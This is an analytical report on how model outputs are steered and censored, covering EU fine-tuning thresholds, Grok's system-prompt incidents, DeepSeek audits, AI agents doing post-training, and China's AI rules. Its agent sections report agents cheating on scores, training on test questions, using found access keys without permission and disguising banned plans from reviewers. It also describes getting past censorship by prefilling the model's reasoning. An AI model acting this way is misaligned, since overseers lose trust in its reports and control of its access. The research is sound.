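A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed figure instead. The figure is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. On H100s running at 30% of peak and costing $2 an hour each, that much compute would cost about $6.2 million and $62,000 respectively.

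R1 1776 fell far below the threshold, which is roughly a third of the original training tokens for a fine-tuner who trains all the weights. DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a fine-tuner would need about 4.9 trillion to reach the threshold. The fine-tuning that produced R1 1776 used an estimated 80 million tokens, about one sixty-thousandth of that amount, but it changed how the model answers questions on some 300 political topics.

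Cursor is well above the threshold. If Cursor supplied three quarters of Composer 2's training compute, it used three times as much compute as the original model, or nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, the figure is about 17 times.

Few others come close to meeting the criterion. The European Commission says that few modifications may currently meet it and that it was set mainly with the future in mind. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Almost all of the hundreds of thousands of models that customers trained through OpenAI's service must have fallen far short of the criterion, since hardly any customer could afford a third of the cost of training a GPT model.

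The guideline lets a company work out in advance whether it is covered, and lets thousands of small businesses adapt a model without first testing it for every possible risk. But compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point out that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model significantly and unexpectedly. Discussing the Commission's earlier draft, they proposed keeping the compute threshold and adding a short assessment of the risks each change creates. Under their proposal, someone who fine-tuned a model on hate speech would count as a provider however little compute they used.

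The threshold is only indicative, as Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) note in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, so the Commission could still decide that a small modification counts. A political slant would be an awkward case because it needn't make the model more general or capable, so the Commission would have to argue that the slant had significantly changed the systemic risk.

Lawyers also disagree about who is responsible below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. Hacker and Holweg argue that it makes little sense to impose duties on a developer that may know nothing about the change. They warn that if modifiers had no duties either, someone could turn a powerful model into a "hate bot"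 without anyone having to assess the danger. They would also treat a company that puts its own brand on a model as the model's provider, which could cover many fine-tuners regardless of how much compute they use.

Even a fine-tuner who becomes a provider has fairly light duties for most models. They must document the changes, have a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. A detailed enough summary could help outsiders notice a slant. The fine-tuner must also assess and reduce dangers to society, including to fundamental rights, but only if the model has systemic risk. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, but its AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

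## System prompts and filters applied while a model runs

A company that runs a model as a service can also control the model's answers without training it, by adding text to what it reads or blocking what it writes.

### The path of one message

Suppose a newspaper has built a chatbot on another company's closed model, and a reader asks it why a minister resigned.

1. The service's software puts the newspaper's system prompt before the question. It may also add search results, notes from the reader's earlier conversations, and instructions from the developer that the newspaper never sees.
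2. An input classifier labels the question. If it flags the question, the service can refuse to answer or send it to a different model. Anthropic's safeguards divert some requests from Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.
3. The model processes all of this text and writes an answer.
4. An output classifier checks the answer, sometimes after the reader has started reading it. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.
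5. The reader sees an answer or a refusal, usually with no sign of which step produced it.

As an operator, the newspaper can change only its own system prompt and filters. The developer's hidden instructions can be long. In October 2026 Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested Grok 4.7 through its API, which businesses use to connect their own software to the model. Every request carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could not see or remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*.

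A single employee of the developer with permission to edit the system prompt may be able to change the answers for every user at once, unless the company requires someone else to approve the edit.

### What an instruction costs

An instruction in a system prompt takes a few minutes to write and little compute to apply. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so processing a 500-token system prompt takes 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP. That is about a hundred-billionth of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the training rule gives for its pre-training. Under the H100 assumptions used earlier, processing the prompt in a billion conversations would add at most about $69,000 in compute costs.

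Training a classifier takes more compute than running a system prompt. Producing the labelled examples for O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, over four million times as much as reading the system prompt once. That much chip time costs only a few hundred dollars.

The classifier then has to process every message. If it processes each token once, the extra computation, as a fraction of the main model's, is roughly the classifier's parameter count divided by the main model's active parameter count. A classifier with 400 million parameters, like O'Brien and colleagues', would add about 1% to the computation needed to run DeepSeek-V3, and one with 8 billion would add 22%.

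Some methods avoid much of this work. The Frontier Model Forum lists linear probes, which are very small classifiers. A probe can use the numbers the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can use one. The Forum also lists prompted classifiers, which are ordinary language models given a written description of what to flag. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open-weight models designed for this purpose.

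A ministry could therefore write "flag any message that criticises the president" and have a working filter the same day, without labelling any examples. It could add a new subject by editing the sentence. A rough filter no longer requires the machine-learning expertise that Ball and Hackemann say is needed to develop a classifier, and they note that pre-trained models are making development easier.

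### Grok's system prompt in 2025

The best-documented changes to a system prompt are those at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers users on his social network X. In February 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 3, users found an instruction in its prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said a former OpenAI employee had made the change without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

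The instruction didn't work very well. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) described, Grok revealed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. After xAI removed the instruction, Euronews asked again and Grok named Musk without hedging.

By April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may also have used other controls, such as fine-tuning. If so, publishing the prompt would not have revealed them.

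The next incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when somebody changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. It stopped within hours, and many of the replies were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

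xAI called the change unauthorised but did not name the person responsible. It said that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. The company promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

On May 15 Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company attributed this to the same change, but The Decoder wrote on May 19 that xAI had not said whether the two were connected. A connection is plausible because the altered prompt reportedly included a general instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. However, the reported wording came from Grok, which could have made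 it up.

### The July update

In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it said that right-wing violence in the US tended to be deadlier, and he promised to fix it. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported another new instruction, to assume that some information from the media is biased.

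On July 8 Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". That day xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and paused Grok's replies in the evening.

In an apology reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a different set of instructions. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, a software update had accidentally restored old lines of the prompt, which stayed in use for 16 hours. They included instructions to reply "just like a human", to reflect the tone of the post and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. xAI said these made Grok echo hate speech from the threads it was replying to.

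The timing fits this explanation, since the "politically incorrect" line had been in place for about two days before the worst posts. But xAI removed both sets of instructions at nearly the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

A company can change a system prompt without specialised expertise, as Ball and Hackemann write, but predicting the effects is harder. None of the lines xAI blamed mentions Jews or Hitler, and its engineers had to run experiments, including tests with parts of the prompt removed, to identify them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts.

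When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said and matched its answer to theirs. Willison reported that xAI responded by changing the prompt again to require answers to come from Grok's own independent analysis.

The New York Times tested the prompts' effect by asking Grok the same 41 political questions under different system prompts that xAI had used. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI's updates up to July 11 had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers. This test is stronger evidence than screenshots from X because the reporters varied the prompt but kept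 the questions the same.

### Claude's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that identified requests related to developing frontier language models and made Claude's help less effective without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, a long technical document. After an outcry among researchers and developers, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*.

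Anthropic introduced the limits as a safety measure, but they could also have hampered its competitors, so the case is hard to judge by Ball and Hackemann's private-interest condition. Few users would have read the system card, but enough people did to get the policy changed within days.

### Finding the stage responsible

To find out where a slant or refusal comes from, an outsider has to change one part of the system at a time. Convovo's study varied web search. Parikh's team asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%.

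Parikh then repeated 30 of the races with search switched off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, but Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. He suggested that GPT's preference came from the model itself, while Grok's depended largely on what it searched for and which sources it used. The hidden tokens in each Grok request might have influenced those searches, but nobody outside the company could test that.

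### Two audits of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 is easier to investigate because people can use it through the company's service or download the weights. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Mandarin, to comment on 646 topics taken from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored.

R1 returned neither reasoning nor an answer for 12 topics. Four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight produced a blank reply. The error messages came from the software around the model, since a language model produces text, not server errors. The blank replies probably had a similar cause.

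R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Qiu and colleagues could also compare the two. For another 72 topics, the reasoning used at least one of the topic's keywords but the answer used none. The comparison can't show whether training or an undisclosed filter removed the keywords. An answer that paraphrased the topic would also count, so the number of evasive answers may be lower. The 20 comparison topics, which included the Maui wildfires, produced no blocked or evasive replies.

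*R1dacted* examined the censorship that remains when R1 runs outside DeepSeek's service. Its dataset contains 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, excluding any that three American models had flagged as harmful. R1 usually skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer in favour of the Chinese government's position. Only 2.7% of the replies were outright refusals, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed almost all of the censorship.

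The researchers kept only prompts that R1 censored, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors in general. They therefore wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics.

The researchers also gave the 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model. V3 gave stock answers to 12.92% and refused 0.48%. Since the two models had the same pre-training, the difference suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its own post-training. However, the researchers used V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which avoided DeepSeek's filters but might have added Microsoft's.

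The clearest comparison in *R1dacted* involves QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers ran the model themselves, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, but it was much stricter on its official website. The website must have added most of that censorship at run time, though the researchers could not see how.

### What a download leaves behind

DeepSeek runs the program that returns "Content Exists Risk" on its own servers, along with any other filters it uses to satisfy Chinese law, so a downloaded copy of R1 lacks them. The downloaded copy still gives the stock answers, because those come from the weights.

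Someone running their own copy can often get round those answers without retraining the model. *R1dacted* reports that R1 rarely censored itself once it had begun to reason. The researchers therefore started its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, and R1 then fully answered 97.86% of the prompts it had censored.

They compared these answers with those of R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version. On a sample of 600 prompts, GPT-4.1 judged the original R1's answer more accurate 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time. R1 1776 answered more reliably, with no censored replies, but a few well-placed words achieved most of what Perplexity got by training on 40,000 prompts.

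The censorship is also easy to train into a model. In another experiment, the team added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also started censoring other Chinese political topics, so training can have side effects, as system prompts can.

### Audits of closed services

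Researchers can't download a closed model, so they usually compare the company's app with its API, and the two can differ considerably. In Convovo's study, the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok at first declined to recommend candidates, but the same companies' models recommended them through the API. Simple rewording got past the refusals and produced largely similar recommendations, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

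Companies sometimes dispute an audit by arguing that it tested a model through the API, where some safeguards may not be active. Anthropic made this argument after Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, found that Claude often gave voters wrong or outdated information. The nonprofit had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

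The app may also give different users different answers. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 Americans ask the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with the memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect is small and the results are preliminary, but an API audit would miss it, and it could become a larger problem if a company deliberately used this memory to persuade users.

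### Whether "superficial" is right

Ball and Hackemann rate run-time controls as "superficial", which is fair for anyone who holds the weights, since the controls don't apply when they run their own copy. The New York Times' test also supports the rating, because xAI's prompts changed Grok's answers on economics but not on abortion.

Most people, however, use closed services and cannot remove the system prompt or filters. Rewording a question may get them round the system prompt, but a separate classifier can still block the answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of the model in which counting the safeguards' refusals as failures lowered its score on graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%, and its rank from second to 94th, although the weights were unchanged.

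A run-time control can also outlast the model it was written for. A company that replaces its model has to post-train the new one but can keep the same classifier and system prompt. The control then lasts until the company removes it, which may happen within hours, as with Grok, or never. On a closed service, no one else can remove it. Ball and Hackemann's table has no row for who can remove a control, and "superficial" describes the control's effect on the model.

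## How far AI agents replace technical skill

In their table, Ball and Hackemann also rate the technical expertise each control needs, from "high" for filtering training data to "low–moderate" for controls applied at run time. They assume that people do the work, but AI agents now do part of it. These agents are language models that can write and run programs, search the web and work for hours on one task.

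Changing what a model will discuss takes several skills. Suppose a ministry wants an open-weight model to stop discussing a protest. Its staff have to get the training software running and collect or write example answers. If the first attempt also makes the model refuse questions about football crowds, they have to decide what to try next. They also have to judge whether the finished model does what the ministry wanted, including in conversations nobody thought to test. AI agents can now do much of the programming and data preparation, and they can choose experiments well when each one gets a score, but their judgement of results is still unreliable.

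### Running the training software

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In its original chart, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that public models were still improving rapidly but remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

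The exact task lengths are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10%.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on post-training directly. It gave each agent a small base model, internet access and one H100 for 10 hours. The agent had to raise the model's score on a given test, finding its own data and writing its own training program.

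In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a 4-billion-parameter model from Google to write short programs. It found a dataset, wrote the training code and added a filter to remove examples that matched the test. The first training run timed out after almost six hours at 38% complete, so the agent cut the data from 203,000 examples to 20,000 and started again. It then fixed an error caused by a missing file and trained once more with the time left. The model went from solving none of the problems to solving 37%. Using Claude cost $4.62, and using the chip cost at most about $30.

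Overall, the agents did much worse than the companies that made the models:

| Average over four small models | All seven tests (weighted) | Using software tools | School mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 70.2 |
| Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 7.8 |
| Base models given a few examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 7.2 |
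| Base models without examples | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 1.3 |

The best agent's lead over base models prompted with examples comes almost entirely from the tool-use test. On the other six tests, after ten hours of training, its results ranged from 7 points behind to 3 points ahead.

These scores date from March 2026 and were rising fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, 17.1%. The benchmark task is also harder than the one most fine-tuners face, because the agents start from a base model, while most fine-tuners can start from a finished assistant. Agents sometimes beat the developers on a single narrow skill. One agent trained Google's model to 89% on tool use, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Making a model avoid one subject is also a narrow goal, so agents may do well at it too.

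Agents have more trouble with the systems that leading developers use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a model to users. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can avoid most of this work because the host manages the chips.

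### Preparing the data

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether an agent could prepare training data for a model slightly more capable than itself. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It had to reduce ten faults at once, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). It could create training data but not change the training method.

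In about 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. It raised the model's score to 65% on an automated audit, in which another model stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The agent optimised for this same audit, so the 65% may be inflated.

An agent that can write 2,400 examples of honest answers can presumably write as many examples of evasive answers about a protest, if it has a list of the nicknames people use for the protest.

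### Choosing experiments

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the agents had to choose their own methods. For each of the ten faults, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and shared their results. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 and saw the model's score before trying again. The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on larger models.

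Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human idea, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

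The experiment is stronger evidence that an agent can replace expertise with cheap trial and error. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each, at $5 per H200-hour, would add $375. The total would be about $1,300, excluding the cost of scoring the models. That would pay one of the human researchers for less than nine hours.

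Agents are worse at improving on methods that people have already refined. Volunteers in a public contest have cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 for each run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% speedup.

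According to The Decoder, the contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but many were not very original. He praised one clever optimisation by GPT-5.5.

Agents' lack of originality does little to prevent misuse, because a censor can usually rely on public training methods such as supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Most of the agents in Chen and colleagues' study also adapted published methods, and 98% of the agents' proposals on sycophancy followed the same earlier paper.

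### Judging the result

Agents do much worse when they have to judge work without a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already judged. Claude Fable 5's picks matched the researchers' 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

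Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Chen and colleagues' agents had an advantage over a model that only reads a proposal, because they saw a score after each experiment and could learn from it.

A method can also score well while damaging the model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general ability, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods all passed, though they reduced the models' ability to follow instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

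Agents sometimes cheat to raise a score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent retrained the same model to get a better score by chance. Rank and colleagues found that some of their agents trained models on the test questions or submitted a finished model they had downloaded. Someone without technical training might not notice. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which even researchers often got the wrong impression from agents' logs. Each run in those projects produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes.

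*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that such errors could convince researchers that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Checking whether a model meets a censor's standard is usually easier. The censor can score the model on a list of questions it must refuse, like the one Chinese developers have to prepare. To measure slant, a language model can judge which answers favour the government, as GPT-4o did for Waight and colleagues.

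Training on a censor's past decisions may also help an agent learn what the censor wants. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that eleven leading models barely beat chance when judging research pitches in management. Models fine-tuned on journals' publication decisions did much better. A censorship office could try the same approach with its own archive of decisions, though the study did not test political material.

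Side effects are harder to anticipate, as the Taiwan experiment in *R1dacted* and Grok's posts about Hitler showed. An agent can test for such problems only if it or a person first identifies them as possible. A company with paying customers has to do much more of this checking than a ministry that doesn't mind a clumsy chatbot.

### What this changes at each stage

None of these studies tested censorship or propaganda, so their consequences for misuse are a matter of inference.

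At run time, an operator can already write a slanted system prompt without technical skill, so agents would not change who can do it. An agent could make the prompt more reliable by testing hundreds of versions against thousands of questions, much as xAI's engineers tested parts of Grok's prompt to find out what had gone wrong.

Agents probably help outsiders most with fine-tuning. Training a small model costs only a few dollars, so for many people the main obstacle has been knowing how to do it. A person who can describe the desired behaviour and recognise it in the results may no longer need to program. The "moderate–high" expertise rating therefore looks too high for routine changes to an open-weight model, though it still fits large-scale reinforcement learning.

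Agents don't remove the main barriers to pre-training. An agent might write a keyword filter or train a classifier, but it can't supply hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power or get an outsider into a developer's systems. The low success rate for launching runs at OpenAI also matters more at this scale, because a mistake can leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

Inside a developer, agents could reduce how many people must take part in a change that some of them would refuse to make. One willing engineer might direct agents to write the examples, train the model and test it. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on agents, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October 2026. But people still do much of the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists research there rather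 than contributing fully autonomously. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

### Whether agents would refuse

Agents might refuse to help, as some employees would, but there is little direct evidence of this. Rank and colleagues asked agents to improve ordinary skills, and Chen and colleagues asked them to make models safer, so the agents had no obvious reason to object. Some did ignore limits on how they could do the work. In Rank and colleagues' study, agents used access keys they had come across to generate training data without permission. In Chen and colleagues' study, eight of the cheating attempts involved disguising a banned plan from the reviewer. Breaking a rule to get a better score is different from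 obeying an order to censor, but these cases suggest that written restrictions alone are not a dependable safeguard.

Developers can also block such work from outside the agent. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5's help with frontier models covered work such as designing pre-training pipelines and the systems that spread training across many chips. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* notes that on June 11, 2026, Anthropic added a classifier like those it uses for other dangerous subjects. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that the boundary between frontier development and other AI research is very blurred, so a classifier may also stop harmless work. These limits concern how powerful a model someone is building, so a small fine-tuning job that gives an existing model a political slant might not trigger them.

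Such safeguards constrain customers more than the developer, which controls the classifier and can retrain the agent. Outsiders can use an open-weight agent and remove its refusals, though this makes it somewhat less capable. In Rank and colleagues' tests, the best open-weight agent, Z.ai's GLM-5, scored 13.9%, between the scores of the Claude models released in September and November 2025. That put it several months behind the best closed agents. An employer could also hide the purpose of the work by dividing it between agents. One agent could collect questions about a protest, and another could train the model to give shorter, more cautious answers to whatever questions that agent is handed.

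## How governments obtain control over models

A government that can give orders to a developer does not need its own engineers or AI agents, so it can do more to a model than its own technical capacity would allow.

Governments can gain control over models in several ways. A parliament can pass a law about what chatbots may say. A regulator can refuse to license a service that fails a test, or block a foreign service. A ministry can decline to buy a model unless the developer changes it. A state can also own the developer. Russia, for example, holds a majority stake in Sberbank, the bank that developed the chatbot GigaChat.

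### China's rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. According to Ball and Hackemann, the measures require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values" and forbid output that threatens national unity, social stability or the government's authority. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company uses only internally or for research. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

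An instruction to uphold socialist values gives engineers little to work with. The detailed requirements are in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the national standards committee TC260 published in February 2024. A revised version became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but developers use it to prepare for an assessment they must pass. The 2023 measures remain the legal basis, and *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites them as the source of China's political limits on chatbots.

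The duties apply to every stage of the control stack. The numbers come from the 2024 version of the standard, and the last row comes from the measures.

| Duty of the developer | Stage |
|---|---|
| Sample each source of training text and reject any with more than 5% illegal or harmful content | Pre-training |
| Keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords that signal prohibited content | Pre-training and run time |
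| Write at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and have it refuse at least 95% of those tested | Post-training or run time |
| Write at least 500 questions it should not refuse, and have it refuse at most 5% of those tested | Post-training or run time |
| Write at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable | The finished service |
| Stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent it and report the case | Run time, then post-training |

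Some of the questions a model should not refuse are about China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot decline every political question, and has to teach it acceptable answers. *R1dacted* found that DeepSeek-R1 censored mostly with stock answers and seldom refused outright, and this requirement may be why.

Developers reportedly prepare far more than the standard's minimum. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 news report that the regulator requires 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline. Both figures are at least ten times the published minimum. Officials may privately require more than the published standard, or the report may describe what cautious developers do.

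Most of that work is human labour, and the developer pays for both the labour and the computing. If each question and its answer came to 1,000 tokens, a model with 37 billion active parameters would need about 5.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to answer all 70,000 questions, which would take one H100 about five hours at 30% of peak. A person who spent a minute checking each answer would need almost 1,170 hours, or about seven months of full-time work.

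The Chinese state also supplies some of the training text. According to Ball and Hackemann, Chinese authorities blocked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2023. Meanwhile, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, was developing a "mainstream values corpus" of text Party leaders consider safe for training. In May 2024 the regulator announced its own chatbot, which would follow political guidelines, including Xi Jinping's 14-point philosophy. It's unclear how much of the official text commercial developers use. They may not need much, since Waight and colleagues found plenty of scripted news in ordinary Chinese web data.

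### The same request about two countries

Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models treat Chinese politics differently from other politics. They wrote 216 lawful, non-violent political requests from an "ordinary citizen". Some asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition, strike or boycott, while others asked for help with a task the user would do alone, such as writing an opinion article. Half supported a government policy and half opposed it.

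Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. One version might mention Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and the third two invented towns. A model that refuses only because it is cautious about protests should refuse all three equally often.

The four Chinese models did not. The table gives the share of English requests that each model refused.

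| Model | About China | About a foreign country |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% |
| Four US models together | 22.9% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek refused 65 of 72 requests about China and 8 of 72 about foreign countries. Requests about invented towns got about the same treatment as those about foreign cities, so Chinese place names caused the difference. Kimi gave a user in a Canadian city a practical plan for a lawful petition, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

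Two AI reviewers judged which replies were refusals. People who labelled a sample of 480 replies without seeing those judgements almost always agreed with them, and their labels showed a similar gap.

The gap was much smaller when the researchers asked in Chinese, about 18 percentage points compared with 62 in English. Evasive replies, such as heavily qualified advice that gave only part of the help, made up 23% of the Chinese answers and 2% of the English ones. Counting them as refusals raises the gap in Chinese to 32 points, about half the English figure. The main result for DeepSeek, 90% against 11%, therefore doesn't represent how it treats users who write in Chinese.

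On average, the four Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests for solo work. They refused organising requests more often even when the campaign supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors similarly deleted posts that might bring crowds together while leaving up a lot of harsh criticism. The gap in refusal rates varied widely between companies. It was 49 percentage points for Doubao and almost zero for DeepSeek.

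The models also refused 42% of requests for solo criticism of a government, which the older censorship often tolerated. When Liu and colleagues asked the four models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three correctly labelled 95% of the solo criticism, so an inability to tell criticism from organising doesn't explain the refusals. One possible explanation is that developers are more afraid of being punished for answering too much than for answering too little.

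If so, a government that leaves the work to companies loses information it might have wanted. Liu and colleagues point out that authoritarian rulers tolerate some criticism because they learn from it about corruption and failed policies. A chatbot that refuses to help write a complaint suppresses that information.

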